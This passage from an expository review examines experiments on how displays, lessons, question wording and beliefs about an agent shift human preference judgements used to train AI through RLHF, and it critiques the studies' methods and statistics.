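Pairs of segments on which two preference models agree provide little evidence about which model people follow. Knox and colleagues therefore generated every possible three-move segment on their map and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sorted the pairs by the gap in partial return and the gap in the change in state value, then sampled from selected combinations of the two. They included many pairs on which the models disagreed, which made a small number of answers more informative.

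The display experiment used the same procedure, and no two participants saw the same pairs. The mix of pairs also differed between groups. Pairs in which one drive ended early made up about 21% of the control group's data, 46% of the partial-return group's and 41% of the regret group's. Some pairs are easier to predict than others, so part of any difference between the groups could come from the pairs instead of the display.

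The later experiments fixed this problem. In the training experiment, every group judged the same 500 pairs of clips, with each of its ten participants judging 50. Both clips in a pair started from the same cell, and the order of the pairs and of the clips within them was random. In 72 pairs, one drive ended early. The rest consisted of random moves, which is closer to what an algorithm would collect in practice.

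Conformity depends heavily on such details. A version of the regret model that always predicts the lower-regret clip matched 56% of answers from the control group in the display experiment, 69% in the training experiment and 70% in the question experiment, though none of these groups had received an intervention. The pairs, the question and the source of participants had all changed, so a conformity score means little outside its own experiment.

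#### Recruitment and pay

For the display experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited and paid people as in the 2022 study, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They required participants to live in the United States and have at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%. For the later experiments, the researchers recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, another online platform for paid studies.

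The researchers aimed for $15 an hour. People who learned no preference model finished in about half the time, so the question experiment paid $3.75 and the training experiment $7.50. The control group in the training experiment also learned no model but received the full $7.50, so it earned roughly twice as much per hour as the trained groups. This is unlikely to have mattered much, but paying each group by its expected time would have avoided any resulting difference in effort or goodwill.

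### Who gets removed

Some participants do not learn the rewards or stop paying attention, so their choices are weak evidence about any preference model. In the training and question experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on the quiz, a threshold they chose from a histogram of the scores. They also removed anyone who ever preferred a clip that ended with hitting a sheep to one that did not, and the last pair always tested for this. They offered each removed participant's place, with the same 50 pairs, to someone new.

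| Experiment | Group | Took part | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Control | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Training | Partial return | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Training | Regret | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Question | Control | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Question | Partial return | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Question | Regret | 22 | 13 | 9 |

The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. They stopped the question experiment at nine people per group because they could not find a tenth passing participant for the regret group before the pool of available participants might have changed. The threshold for the display experiment was 4.5 out of 7, but a data management error destroyed the records of those removed, so their number and groups are unknown.

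#### How screening can undo randomisation

Random assignment makes the groups comparable when they form. If researchers remove people later, the groups stay comparable only if the intervention does not affect who is removed.

Suppose half of all recruits are careful and follow the target model in 80% of their choices, while the other half are careless and follow it in 60%. A training course changes nobody's choices but helps careless people pass the screening quiz. In the control group, only careful people pass, so the group scores 80%. In the trained group, everyone passes and the group scores 70%, so the course appears to have made people worse. A tedious course could instead appear to improve people's choices by causing careless people to fail the quiz.

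The regret training may well have affected the quiz results. It taught people to count what the vehicle could still earn after the clip, which should help them answer whether roadblocks and brick areas are ever worth crossing (the correct answer is "yes, in certain circumstances"). The partial-return training taught people to ignore what might happen later. The groups were also small, so chance could explain some of the difference between 1 removal out of 11 and 9 out of 19.

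The experiment probably understated the benefit of the regret training. If the people who failed the quiz also conformed less, removing nearly half of the control group raised that group's score. But this is a guess about people whose choices the analysis left out. The partial-return result could also be biased, even though the partial-return and control groups had equal removal rates, because the training could have changed which people failed without changing how many did.

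The sheep rule is also a problem because it removes people based on the choices that the study is meant to measure. Neither preference model predicts a preference for a collision, so removing everyone who shows that preference raises conformity most in the group where such choices were most common.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also discarded "can't tell" answers. In the training experiment, the control group gave 27 of these, the regret group 9 and the partial-return group 3. For the paired comparison of cross-entropy, they dropped a pair from every group if anyone answered "can't tell" to it. This keeps the pairs identical across groups but removes some that were hard to judge.

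#### Better ways to screen

The simplest remedy is to screen people before assigning them to groups. All groups need to learn the same rewards, so researchers can teach these first, give the quiz, and randomise only the people who pass. The intervention then cannot affect who enters the study. Screening does not catch people who lose concentration later, but an attention check unrelated to the target model could identify them.

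A study should also report results for everyone it assigned, not only for those who passed the screening. Including people who never learned the rewards will usually make a real effect look smaller, but it keeps the randomised groups intact. If both analyses agree, the screening had little effect on the result. Setting the passing threshold before seeing any scores would remove another choice that can influence the result.

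Some studies avoid the problem by having each person take part in every condition. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) used this design and excluded 5 of 106 participants, all for taking more than 100 minutes. Each exclusion removed the same person from both sides of the comparison, so the conditions stayed balanced. This design works better for testing changes to a display or a question than for testing training, since people cannot unlearn a lesson before they enter the control condition.

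### Two scores for conformity

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured conformity to the target preference model with two scores, cross-entropy loss and accuracy.

#### Cross-entropy with a fitted scale

The first score is the average cross-entropy loss, with the gap between the two clips multiplied by a positive scale before it enters the logistic curve. This scale is the inverse of the temperature and describes how consistently people choose the better clip, which the taught rewards do not determine.

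The scale can change the result completely. Suppose clip B has 6 more points of regret than clip A, so the regret model favours A:

| Scale | Probability of choosing A | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Suppose a group chooses A in 80% of such comparisons. At a scale of 1, the model's average loss is 1.20, much worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip, even though the model usually predicts the right answer. The few contrary answers add so much loss that they outweigh the rest. At a scale of 0.23, the model gives A a probability of 0.80, and the average loss falls to 0.50. Without a fitted scale, the score would mainly measure the model's overconfidence.

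Knox and colleagues fitted the scale on nine-tenths of the choices, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every choice had been used for testing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried 25 values on each group's data and kept the one with the lowest loss. Choosing and testing the scale on the same answers gives the model an advantage, but it should be tiny because only one number is fitted to several hundred answers.

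The range of values matters more. The paper describes the scales as running from about −1 to 1, but its formula reaches only about 0.10. If the researchers used this formula, the best scale for a consistent group could lie outside the range tested. In the example, even a group that always chose A would have a loss of about 0.43. The limited range would therefore make very consistent groups look more like inconsistent ones. It would not reverse the result of the display experiment, where each target model fitted its own intervention group better than the control group at every positive scale tested.

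#### Accuracy without noise

The second score is the accuracy of a *noiseless* model, which has no logistic curve and always predicts that the person will choose the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret. Accuracy is the share of answers the model predicts correctly. This score needs no scale, and it does not assume that people make more mistakes when two clips are close.

However, accuracy counts choosing the worse clip as one error whether the difference is 1 point or 50. With a scale of 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.74 for the first choice and 5.01 for the second. Accuracy also depends on how a study counts ties, which are common for partial return because many short clips cross the same surfaces. If the model predicts a tie and the person picks a clip, the study could count this as an error, as half an error, or not at all.

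Cross-entropy and accuracy can disagree, so a study's conclusion can depend on which one it reports. In a later experiment with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path reflected better decision-making. By cross-entropy, this group's preferences conformed to the regret model slightly more than the control group's did. By accuracy they conformed less, at 61% against 66%.

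Both scores can also rise because people have learned the rewards better, even if they use them in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked for this by scoring the groups under both preference models. If an intervention had only improved people's knowledge of the rewards, its group should have had the lowest loss under both models, and no group did in the three main experiments. This is good evidence that better knowledge was not the whole explanation, but it could still have contributed. Comparing the quiz scores of everyone assigned to each group, including those later removed, would show how much the groups' knowledge differed.

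## Showing, teaching and rewording: moving choices toward an assumed model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran two follow-ups to their experiments with a display, lessons and reworded questions. One tested the lessons in a new game, and the other tested reworded questions in a game with random outcomes. The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that the noiseless target model predicted correctly.

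| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lessons | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lessons | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lessons, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Lessons, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
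| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The display and the lessons moved choices a long way toward partial return. In every control group where the two models competed, choices already favored regret over partial return, and only the display moved choices more than 10 points further toward regret.

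### Displaying the score

In one of the two clips, the delivery vehicle turns away to drive over two coins, and in the other it heads straight for its destination. A participant in the partial-return group would see a "score" of −1 beside the detour and −3 beside the direct route, along with the points that made up each total. A participant in the regret group would see three numbers beside each clip: the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the clip's moves, and the "opportunity cost", which is the difference between the two. These are 46, 44 and 2 for the detour, and 46, 46 and 0 for the direct route. The control group saw only the clips.

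The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but accuracy rose by 27 points for partial return and 20 for regret. So people who had learned the same rewards could make choices that fit either formula, depending on which score appeared beside the clips. About a quarter of the answers did not match the target model even with its score on the screen. Some of these may have involved ties, and others probably came from people who watched the clips and decided for themselves.

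This intervention is a proof of concept and not a practical tool. The interface needs the reward function to calculate the scores, and a researcher who already has it doesn't need to infer it from choices.

It is also unclear whether the display would work as well outside the delivery game. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm whose task was to open a window. They saw the total reward of each clip, yet most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons. The reward formula combines how close the arm is to the handle with how far the window has opened, but it has no term for smooth or direct movement, so a volunteer who cared about those qualities had good reason to choose a lower-scoring clip.

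The volunteers also had less reason to trust the displayed total. They received a description of the task and a short practice round, whereas the delivery participants had learned the value of every object and watched their score change as they drove. The robotics researchers did not report how often volunteers went against the total and had no comparison group that worked without the display, so it may still have moved some choices toward the higher total. The example still shows that displaying a score is not enough to make people choose by it, particularly if the score leaves out something they can see and care about.

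### Teaching people to choose by a formula

Lessons are more practical, because people can learn a rule and then apply it without seeing any scores. The partial-return group in the training experiment went through these steps:

1. Participants drove on small maps while the interface showed the "score so far", and they learned how to calculate it.
2. They calculated it for three clips, with feedback, and then drove on more maps to watch it change.
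3. They compared six pairs of clips without any instructions on how to choose.
4. The researchers told them to choose the clip with the higher score so far and took them through a detailed example.
5. They compared six more pairs. After each answer, the interface told them whether they were right and explained why one clip was better.
6. The researchers warned them not to choose a clip because the van looked likely to score more later.
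7. They compared another six pairs, again with feedback.
8. They drove on the main map and then compared 50 pairs from it, without feedback.

The regret group followed the same plan but had more to learn. After the score so far, participants learned the "biggest possible score increase", which is the value of the state where the clip ends. Adding the two gives the "biggest possible final score". This is −1 + 45 = 44 for the detour over the coins and −3 + 49 = 46 for the direct route, so the direct route is better. Participants practised calculating each new quantity on three clips. They were warned not to choose a clip merely because it had the higher score so far, which was the opposite of the other group's warning.

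Strictly speaking, these participants learned to compare changes in expected return, which is equivalent to comparing regret in this deterministic game. The researchers left the starting value out of the lesson because both clips in a pair started from the same cell.

Both groups practised on the same pairs, taken from maps other than the main one. In some pairs, the two clips had equal partial returns. In others, one clip had the higher partial return but also the higher regret, so the two groups had to give opposite answers. In the rest, one clip was better by both measures. If participants had practised only on these, they could have got every answer right without learning the rule they were supposed to follow.

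After the lessons, each target model predicted about 75% of its group's answers. This was 22 points above the control group for partial return but only 7 for regret, because untrained people already chose by regret fairly often. Some of the change may have come from the question, which named the taught quantity. In the later experiment on wording, a much vaguer question raised accuracy for partial return by 10 points without any lessons.

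In a survey, trained participants rated how often they had agreed that the taught quantity identified the better path, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial-return group. The partial-return group had therefore learned to apply a rule they did not fully accept. This fits the aim of changing how people answer without changing what they want. An algorithm that assumes partial return needs people to judge each clip only by what happened in it, even if they believe that what comes next matters more. But annotators who doubt a rule may not keep following it through weeks of work, and the experiment covered only 50 comparisons.

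Practice scores gave little indication of who would follow the rule later. Everyone in the partial-return group conformed equally well on the last six practice pairs, so their scores could not predict differences in the main task. In the regret group, the correlation between practice and main-task scores was −0.14, which means very little with ten people.

### Taking the lesson to a new game

In real use, the researcher doesn't know the reward function for the task of interest, so the interface can't tell annotators whether they have applied the rule correctly in that task. Annotators have to learn the rule in a practice game and then apply it to the real task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the training carries over by giving the same lessons in the delivery game and then moving everyone to a game about a spaceship flying to Earth. Participants also learned the new game's rewards.

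The new game has the same structure but different values. An ordinary move subtracts 5 points, and a move into an asteroid field subtracts 15. A gold nugget adds 3 and space junk subtracts 1. Reaching Earth adds 50, and the worst ending subtracts 100. The control group learned both games but received no lesson in how to choose.

The partial-return lesson carried over very well. Accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 60.0% in the control group, and was the highest of any intervention in the study. The regret lesson had no visible effect on accuracy, which was 72.6% in the trained group and 72.9% in the control group. Cross-entropy also showed no benefit, with the trained group fitting regret slightly worse than the control group.

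The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. Their survey gives this explanation some support:

| Question (answers from 1 to 7) | Partial-return group | Regret group |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult was it to focus? (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| How good are you at determining the taught quantity? (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| How often did you agree with the taught rule? (7 = always) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

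All three differences were statistically significant. In the original training experiment, where both lessons worked, the differences on the first two questions were not significant. The regret group also agreed with its rule more than the partial-return group did, so reluctance is unlikely to explain the result.

However, an average of 2.4 is still close to "very easy" on a seven-point scale, which doesn't suggest exhaustion. The answers about ability suggest a simpler explanation, which is that regret is hard to work out in an unfamiliar game. People find the score so far by adding up three moves, which works the same way in any game. But to find the biggest possible final score, they have to plan the best route from the end of the clip using the new game's point values. In the delivery game, crossing two brick cells in a row loses 4 points, and so does driving around them on plain road.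 In the space game, crossing two asteroid cells loses 30 points and flying around them loses 20. Habits learned on the first map can therefore mislead people on the second, even if they aren't tired.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If participants were tired, conformity should fall over the 50 comparisons, and a break before the new game should help. If they had trouble planning, they should do worst on pairs where the best route is hard to find, and more practice in the new game should help.

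The researchers also point to the high starting point, since untrained people in the space game already gave the answer that regret predicts 73% of the time. In the delivery game, the display and the lessons had raised this figure only to about 75%. If that is close to the most that people can manage, there was little room for improvement, and a study with ten people per group could not reliably detect a gain of two or three points. This would explain the missing effect without fatigue. The researchers add that the control group's choices fitted regret better than trained choices fitted partial return, but measured by accuracy the fit was worse, at 73% against 86%.

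One proposal is to teach people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation. This seems sensible, since people's choices tend to follow regret even without teaching, and step-by-step arithmetic may replace a quick judgement that was already fairly good. But no experiment has yet compared the two ways of teaching.

### Changing only the question

A new question costs almost nothing and requires no teaching. The researchers proposed possible wordings themselves, narrowed them to three for each model, and chose between those by ranked vote. The three groups of nine people then answered different questions about the same pairs:

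- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes raised accuracy for partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, a statistically significant change but less than half of the improvement after the lessons. In all three groups, people still looked ahead, choosing partly by how good the vehicle's final position was and not only by the points inside the clip. The final position had influenced choices much less after the display or the lesson in partial return.

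The question about decision-making made no clear difference. Cross-entropy improved very slightly, while accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. The paper's summary of results marks both as non-significant trends in the intended direction, which is wrong for accuracy. People who already judge a path by where it leads may read "Which path do you prefer?" as a question about good driving.

Other wordings might have done better. One of the rejected questions for partial return was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" This is close to a definition of partial return, since it excludes any value after the path. With "immediate outcomes", people have to decide how soon an outcome must come to count as immediate. The researchers relied on their own judgement of which wording would guide people best, which they could have tested in a small trial with participants.

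#### Random tunnels

The researchers used the version of the game with random tunnels to separate regret from change in expected return. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the vehicle is far from its destination, because the exit may be much closer. Entering one near the destination is a mistake, even if the vehicle happens to come out in a better place.

One group again answered the question about decision-making. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Neither question significantly moved choices toward its target.

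The question about which path to start with had one significant effect. Measured by cross-entropy, it moved choices toward regret, which was not the intended model. Choosing a path "to start with" may make people think like a driver at the beginning of a journey, who doesn't yet know where a tunnel will lead. The researchers wanted people to consider the result, but from that position they would naturally ask whether entering the tunnel is wise, which is what regret measures.

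A researcher who chose a preference model based on what this question was meant to ask would have chosen the wrong one. It would be safer to first collect some answers in a game with known rewards, find out which model fits them best, and then use the question where the rewards are unknown.

### Did people just learn the rewards better?

Participants who see the score beside every clip, or practise calculating it, may simply remember better what coins and roadblocks are worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that everyone they kept had passed the quiz, though participants could pass with plenty left to learn. They add that no group in the three main experiments fitted both preference models best.

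Comparing each group with its control group gives a sharper test, because better knowledge of the rewards should improve the fit to both models, while a change of rule may worsen the fit to one.

The partial-return lessons clearly pass this test. In both the delivery game and the space game, the choices of people who received them fit the regret model less well than the control group's choices. Better knowledge of the rewards cannot easily explain this difference, because the regret model uses the same rewards.

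The evidence for the regret lessons is weaker. In the delivery game, the regret group's choices fitted the regret model best, as intended, but they also fitted the partial return model better than the control group's did. One would expect this if the lessons had made people more knowledgeable or careful as well as changing the rule they used to choose.

In the experiment with random tunnels, the group that chose a path "to start with" had the best fit under both models, a pattern the researchers themselves associate with better understanding. But people saw the question only after the lessons, so it could not have taught them what a coin is worth. It may have made them think harder, or chance may have put more consistent people in that group of ten. The two models also make identical predictions for any pair in which neither vehicle enters a tunnel, so people who became more consistent on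 those pairs would fit both models better.

A more direct test would ask the same people to judge the same clips twice, once by the score so far and once by the highest possible final score. If they could switch between the two on request, that would show their rule for judging was changing while their knowledge of the rewards stayed the same.

### Training people to demonstrate and to give rewards

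Robotics researchers have tried similar training with people who teach robots by demonstration, showing the right action in chosen situations. Some of this work uses *machine teaching*, the mathematical study of the smallest and most informative set of examples from which a given algorithm can learn. Researchers can use this ideal set as a standard for judging and guiding human teachers.

*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) is the closest comparison because its participants gave rewards instead of showing actions. Participants saw a robot arm's position and a proposed movement on a screen, and used a slider to set the reward for that movement. The robot needed at least eight ratings to learn a skill. The two skills were reaching a point and reaching a line.

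For the point, the ideal reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the target plus the squared size of the movement. The ten people in the guided group practised on this skill in five stages while a second bar on the slider showed them the ideal reward. They learned that equal distances deserve equal rewards, that the direction of the movement makes no difference, that larger distances deserve lower rewards, and that larger movements do too. In the last stage, they rated random examples. Another ten people rated the same examples without seeing the ideal reward. Both groups taught both skills before and after this practice, always without help. In the guided group, the errors changed as follows:

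| Measure | Point (practised) | Line (not practised) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the given and ideal rewards | 83% smaller | 64% smaller |
| Gap between the robot's path and the ideal path | 89% smaller | 70% smaller, not significant |

The control group showed no significant improvement on either skill. The paper's headline claim is that guidance improved robot learning, measured by the robot's path, by 89% on the practised skill and 70% on the other. The 89% is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the 70% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). People also gave more accurate rewards for the line, which is firmer evidence of transfer. Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's path was a poor measure for that skill because different ways of reaching the line can earn the same total reward.

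The guidance still had an effect in the tests, when the ideal reward was hidden. But participants had learned the reward function itself. In one practice example, the arm reached the target in a single large movement and received the lowest reward of all, because the formula discourages large movements. The researchers call this counterintuitive. A participant who thought a quick arrival was good had to give up that opinion to score well. This would be the wrong kind of influence in a study of preferences, because it changes what people report wanting and not only how they express it.

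An earlier study avoided this problem by leaving the target behaviour alone and guiding only the choice of examples. Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, asked 32 people to teach a motorised pendulum two ways of moving. Participants saw the desired motion and picked two combinations of angle and speed, and the system supplied the correct motor force for each, with a little noise. Two examples are enough to work out the two numbers that control the pendulum, but if the examples are very similar, a small amount of noise ruins the estimate. The guidance was therefore a score out of 100:

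score = 100 × |det Φ|

Each column of the matrix Φ describes one of the two examples. If both columns have length 1, the determinant is the sine of the angle between them, so the score is 0 when the columns point in the same direction and 100 when they are at right angles.

The guided group's examples improved by an average of 39 points while it could see the score, and the control group's got 4 points worse. Once the score was removed, the guided group's improvement on the same skill shrank to 3 points. On the second skill, which was never scored for either group, the guided group finished 35 points above its starting level and the control group 1 point below. Aoyama and Howard see this as a sign that people had learned a general principle, but it is hard to see why such a principle would help with a new skill and not with the one they had practised. With so few people, either result could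 be a fluke.

A robot can also guide its teacher through the demonstrations it requests. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested a system that requests demonstrations from easy starting positions first and harder ones later. Twenty-six people used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube around an obstacle. They gave ten demonstrations from positions they chose, ten from positions the robot requested, and ten more from positions they chose. Then they taught a similar task with an extra obstacle. In a comparison group, the robot requested demonstrations wherever it was most uncertain.

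After the guided round, demonstrations from the easy-to-hard group produced a median success rate of 90%, compared with 0% in the other group. On the new task, the medians were 45% and 0%. These gaps exaggerate the effect on the teachers, because each group's demonstrations went into a different learning algorithm. Even with an expert's demonstrations, the comparison algorithm reached only about 40% on the first task, while the new one reached 100%. The improvement from before to after guidance is a fairer measure, with a median of 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the other. Some of that improvement could be due to practice, since there was no unguided group. About 54% of the easy-to-hard group said they had started choosing positions of increasing difficulty themselves, which is more direct evidence that the robot's requests changed how they taught.

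In all three robotics studies, people took the final tests soon after the guidance ended. Participants in the lessons on partial return and regret also began the 50 comparisons straight after practice, and every question reminded them of the rule. None of these studies reports bringing people back on another day. Anyone running an annotation project for weeks would need to know how quickly the effect fades and whether a short refresher restores it.

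## What people believe about the agent and about their own role

The displays, lessons and reworded questions changed what people knew about a clip or how they compared it with another. Even when people know the rewards perfectly, their choices can also depend on how well they expect the agent to behave after training and what they think their answers are for.

### Expecting an imperfect agent

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road well away from it. The short road is better if the car steers perfectly, but not if it sometimes swerves. Two people who agree on how much time matters and how bad a crash would be can still prefer different clips because they expect the car to drive differently.

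The regret model leaves no room for this disagreement. It scores every action with V* and Q*, which assume that the agent will act as well as possible from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace that perfect policy with the one the person expects the agent to follow after training. If V_b and Q_b are the values under this expected policy, each action has a believed advantage:

Adv_b(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s)

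Their *belief-based preference model* adds up these advantages over each clip and puts the difference through the usual logistic curve (leaving out the discount factor and the temperature):

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ Adv_b in clip 1 − Σ Adv_b in clip 2)))

For a person who expects perfect behaviour, this is the regret model.

A person's preference between two clips can depend heavily on how they expect the agent to act afterwards. In a smaller example, the agent can make a safe move, which leads to nothing, or a risky move, after which it must choose between gaining 10 points and losing 10. The person compares a clip of each move, and both clips stop before this second choice. If the person thinks the agent will choose well with probability q, the risky move is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10.

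| Believed chance of a good second choice | Value of the risky move | Probability of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | more than 0.999 |
| 60% | 2 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40% | −2 | 0.12 |

The regret model always gives the answer in the first row. The partial-return model always gives 0.50, because neither clip contains any reward. Nothing in this game is random, but the second choice is still a risk for the person, because an answer about the first move does not control it.

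Marklund and Van Roy's robot example involved a similar problem, in which a person held a false belief about the grid. Their method tries to use people's choices to infer what they expect. Dandekar and colleagues instead ask what people ought to expect. Of all the possible sets of answers to a fixed set of clip pairs, one would produce the best policy if the agent were trained on it. They define an ideal belief as any belief that would lead a person to give those answers.

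People should ideally expect the agent to behave perfectly if they can give unlimited answers without errors and the agent can carry out any policy. That expectation may no longer be ideal if the answers are few or noisy, or if the agent has a physical limitation such as a wide turning circle. This definition of an ideal expectation is hard to use in practice, because a person would need to know how training will turn out before it starts.

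### What a wrong belief can cost

A theorem limits the damage from a wrong belief about one action in one state. Let δ be the difference between the person's value for that action and the ideal one, and let γ be the discount factor. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

A belief error of size δ can make a person prefer an action that is worse by up to δ. In the worst case, the agent faces the same choice at every step, so it loses δ, then γδ, then γ²δ, and these losses add up to δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a belief error of 2 points leads to a total loss of at most 20 points. The delivery game does not discount later rewards, so the limit there is infinite.

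The theorem assumes one-step clips, a person who follows their belief without error, and an agent that can store a separate action for every state and obeys all the answers. The proof also assumes that the ideal belief contains the true values of the best achievable policy, which the definition does not require. Suppose the agent in the small example will always choose badly after the risky move. A person who expects it to choose well 49% of the time has an ideal belief, because they prefer the safe move. Someone who expects 51% values the risky move only 0.4 points more than the first person does, but that is enough to prefer it to the safe move, and the agent loses 10 points. The theorem is sound only if δ measures the distance from the true values.

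Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to several wrong beliefs by replacing δ with the largest error, but errors can add together. If a person overrates the worse of two actions by 1 point and underrates the better one by 1 point, the action they prefer can be worse by almost 2 points, so the limit should be twice as large.

The researchers also tested wrong beliefs in a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid. Reaching the goal earned 200 points, entering either of two cliff cells lost 200, and each ordinary step lost 1. The agent's *noise* was the chance that it would act at random instead of as intended. Simulated people compared random journeys while assuming a noise level that could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

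| Noise that people assumed | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is an actual noise of 0.1, where the correct assumption gave 1.47 and assuming a perfect agent gave 3.11. For every agent, assuming a noise of 0.1 was worse than assuming a perfect agent, so results did not get steadily worse as the assumption moved away from the truth.

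Dandekar and colleagues conclude that it is often a mistake to assume an optimal agent, since noisy agents trained on such answers walked too near the cliffs. But in their table, assuming a perfect agent never lost more than about 1.1 points compared with the best result in the same column, while assuming a noise of 0.3 lost 6.2 points if the agent was perfect. On this grid, someone who didn't know how noisy the agent would be should have assumed it was perfect. That could change in a more dangerous environment.

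### A video of good or bad driving

To test whether beliefs about an agent affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then wrote about the skills the car still needed. The third group saw no video. All three knew that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

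Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The clips in each pair were equally long and showed legal driving on the same route, but one car saved time and the other was more cautious. In one pair, the first car overtook a slow vehicle and the second stayed behind it. The overtaking succeeded, so the only safety reason to prefer the second clip was concern about how the car might handle such a manoeuvre in future.

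The researchers kept 146 people who passed two attention checks, then removed 8 at random to leave 46 in each of three groups. They averaged each person's answers and compared the groups with a rank-based Kruskal-Wallis test. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). In follow-up comparisons, people who had seen the crash video preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). With this effect size and no ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time.

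Neither video group differed significantly from the group without a video (p = 0.23 for the crash and 0.85 for the good driving). The experiment shows that the two videos had different effects, but not whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both.

A bigger problem is that the analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The researchers wanted to reduce noise from confusion and uncertainty, but the videos may have changed people's confidence as well as their preferences. Two groups that made the same choices could therefore look very different in the analysis. For example, everyone in both groups might prefer the cautious clip in 8 pairs and the fast clip in 7. If people who saw the crash video felt extremely confident about all 8 cautious choices but only 3 of the fast ones, 73% of their remaining answers would be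 cautious. If people who saw the video of good driving felt extremely confident about all 7 fast choices but only 4 of the cautious ones, that share would be 36%.

The attention checks have the same weakness. To pass, people had to strongly prefer the better driving and report extreme confidence. One check showed a car hitting a guardrail, and people who had just watched a crash may have felt more certain of their answer. The paper gives the total number of people removed but not how many came from each group. Analyzing all the answers, with confidence as a separate outcome, would show whether the videos changed what people preferred or only how sure they were.

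Even if the effect is real, the crash video may have worked by making accidents vivid, without changing what people expected of this particular car. The written comments offer some evidence against this. GPT-4 rated how safe the comments made the car sound, and those written after the crash video scored lower. A further test could show another group a crash by an unrelated human driver. If these people also became more cautious, beliefs about the agent would not explain the effect.

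Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about an agent's known limitations, or showing them clips of its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Telling them about limitations seems sound if they can understand the information. Clips could mislead them early in training, because the ideal belief about the agent depends on how it will behave when training ends. People who watch an agent that still drives badly may reject every overtaking manoeuvre, and the agent may then never learn to overtake.

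### Knowing that the answers train an AI

A person who knows that an algorithm will learn from their choice can use the choice to teach it. In the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any offer, but many people reject low ones.

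In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Half the offers supposedly came from a person and half from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference. About half of the participants were told that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did (p = 0.01), but did not reject higher offers more often.

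People training an AI they would face themselves might have rejected unfair offers to get better offers later. A second experiment with 335 people therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group. Treiman and colleagues do not give standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply differences of about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the second.

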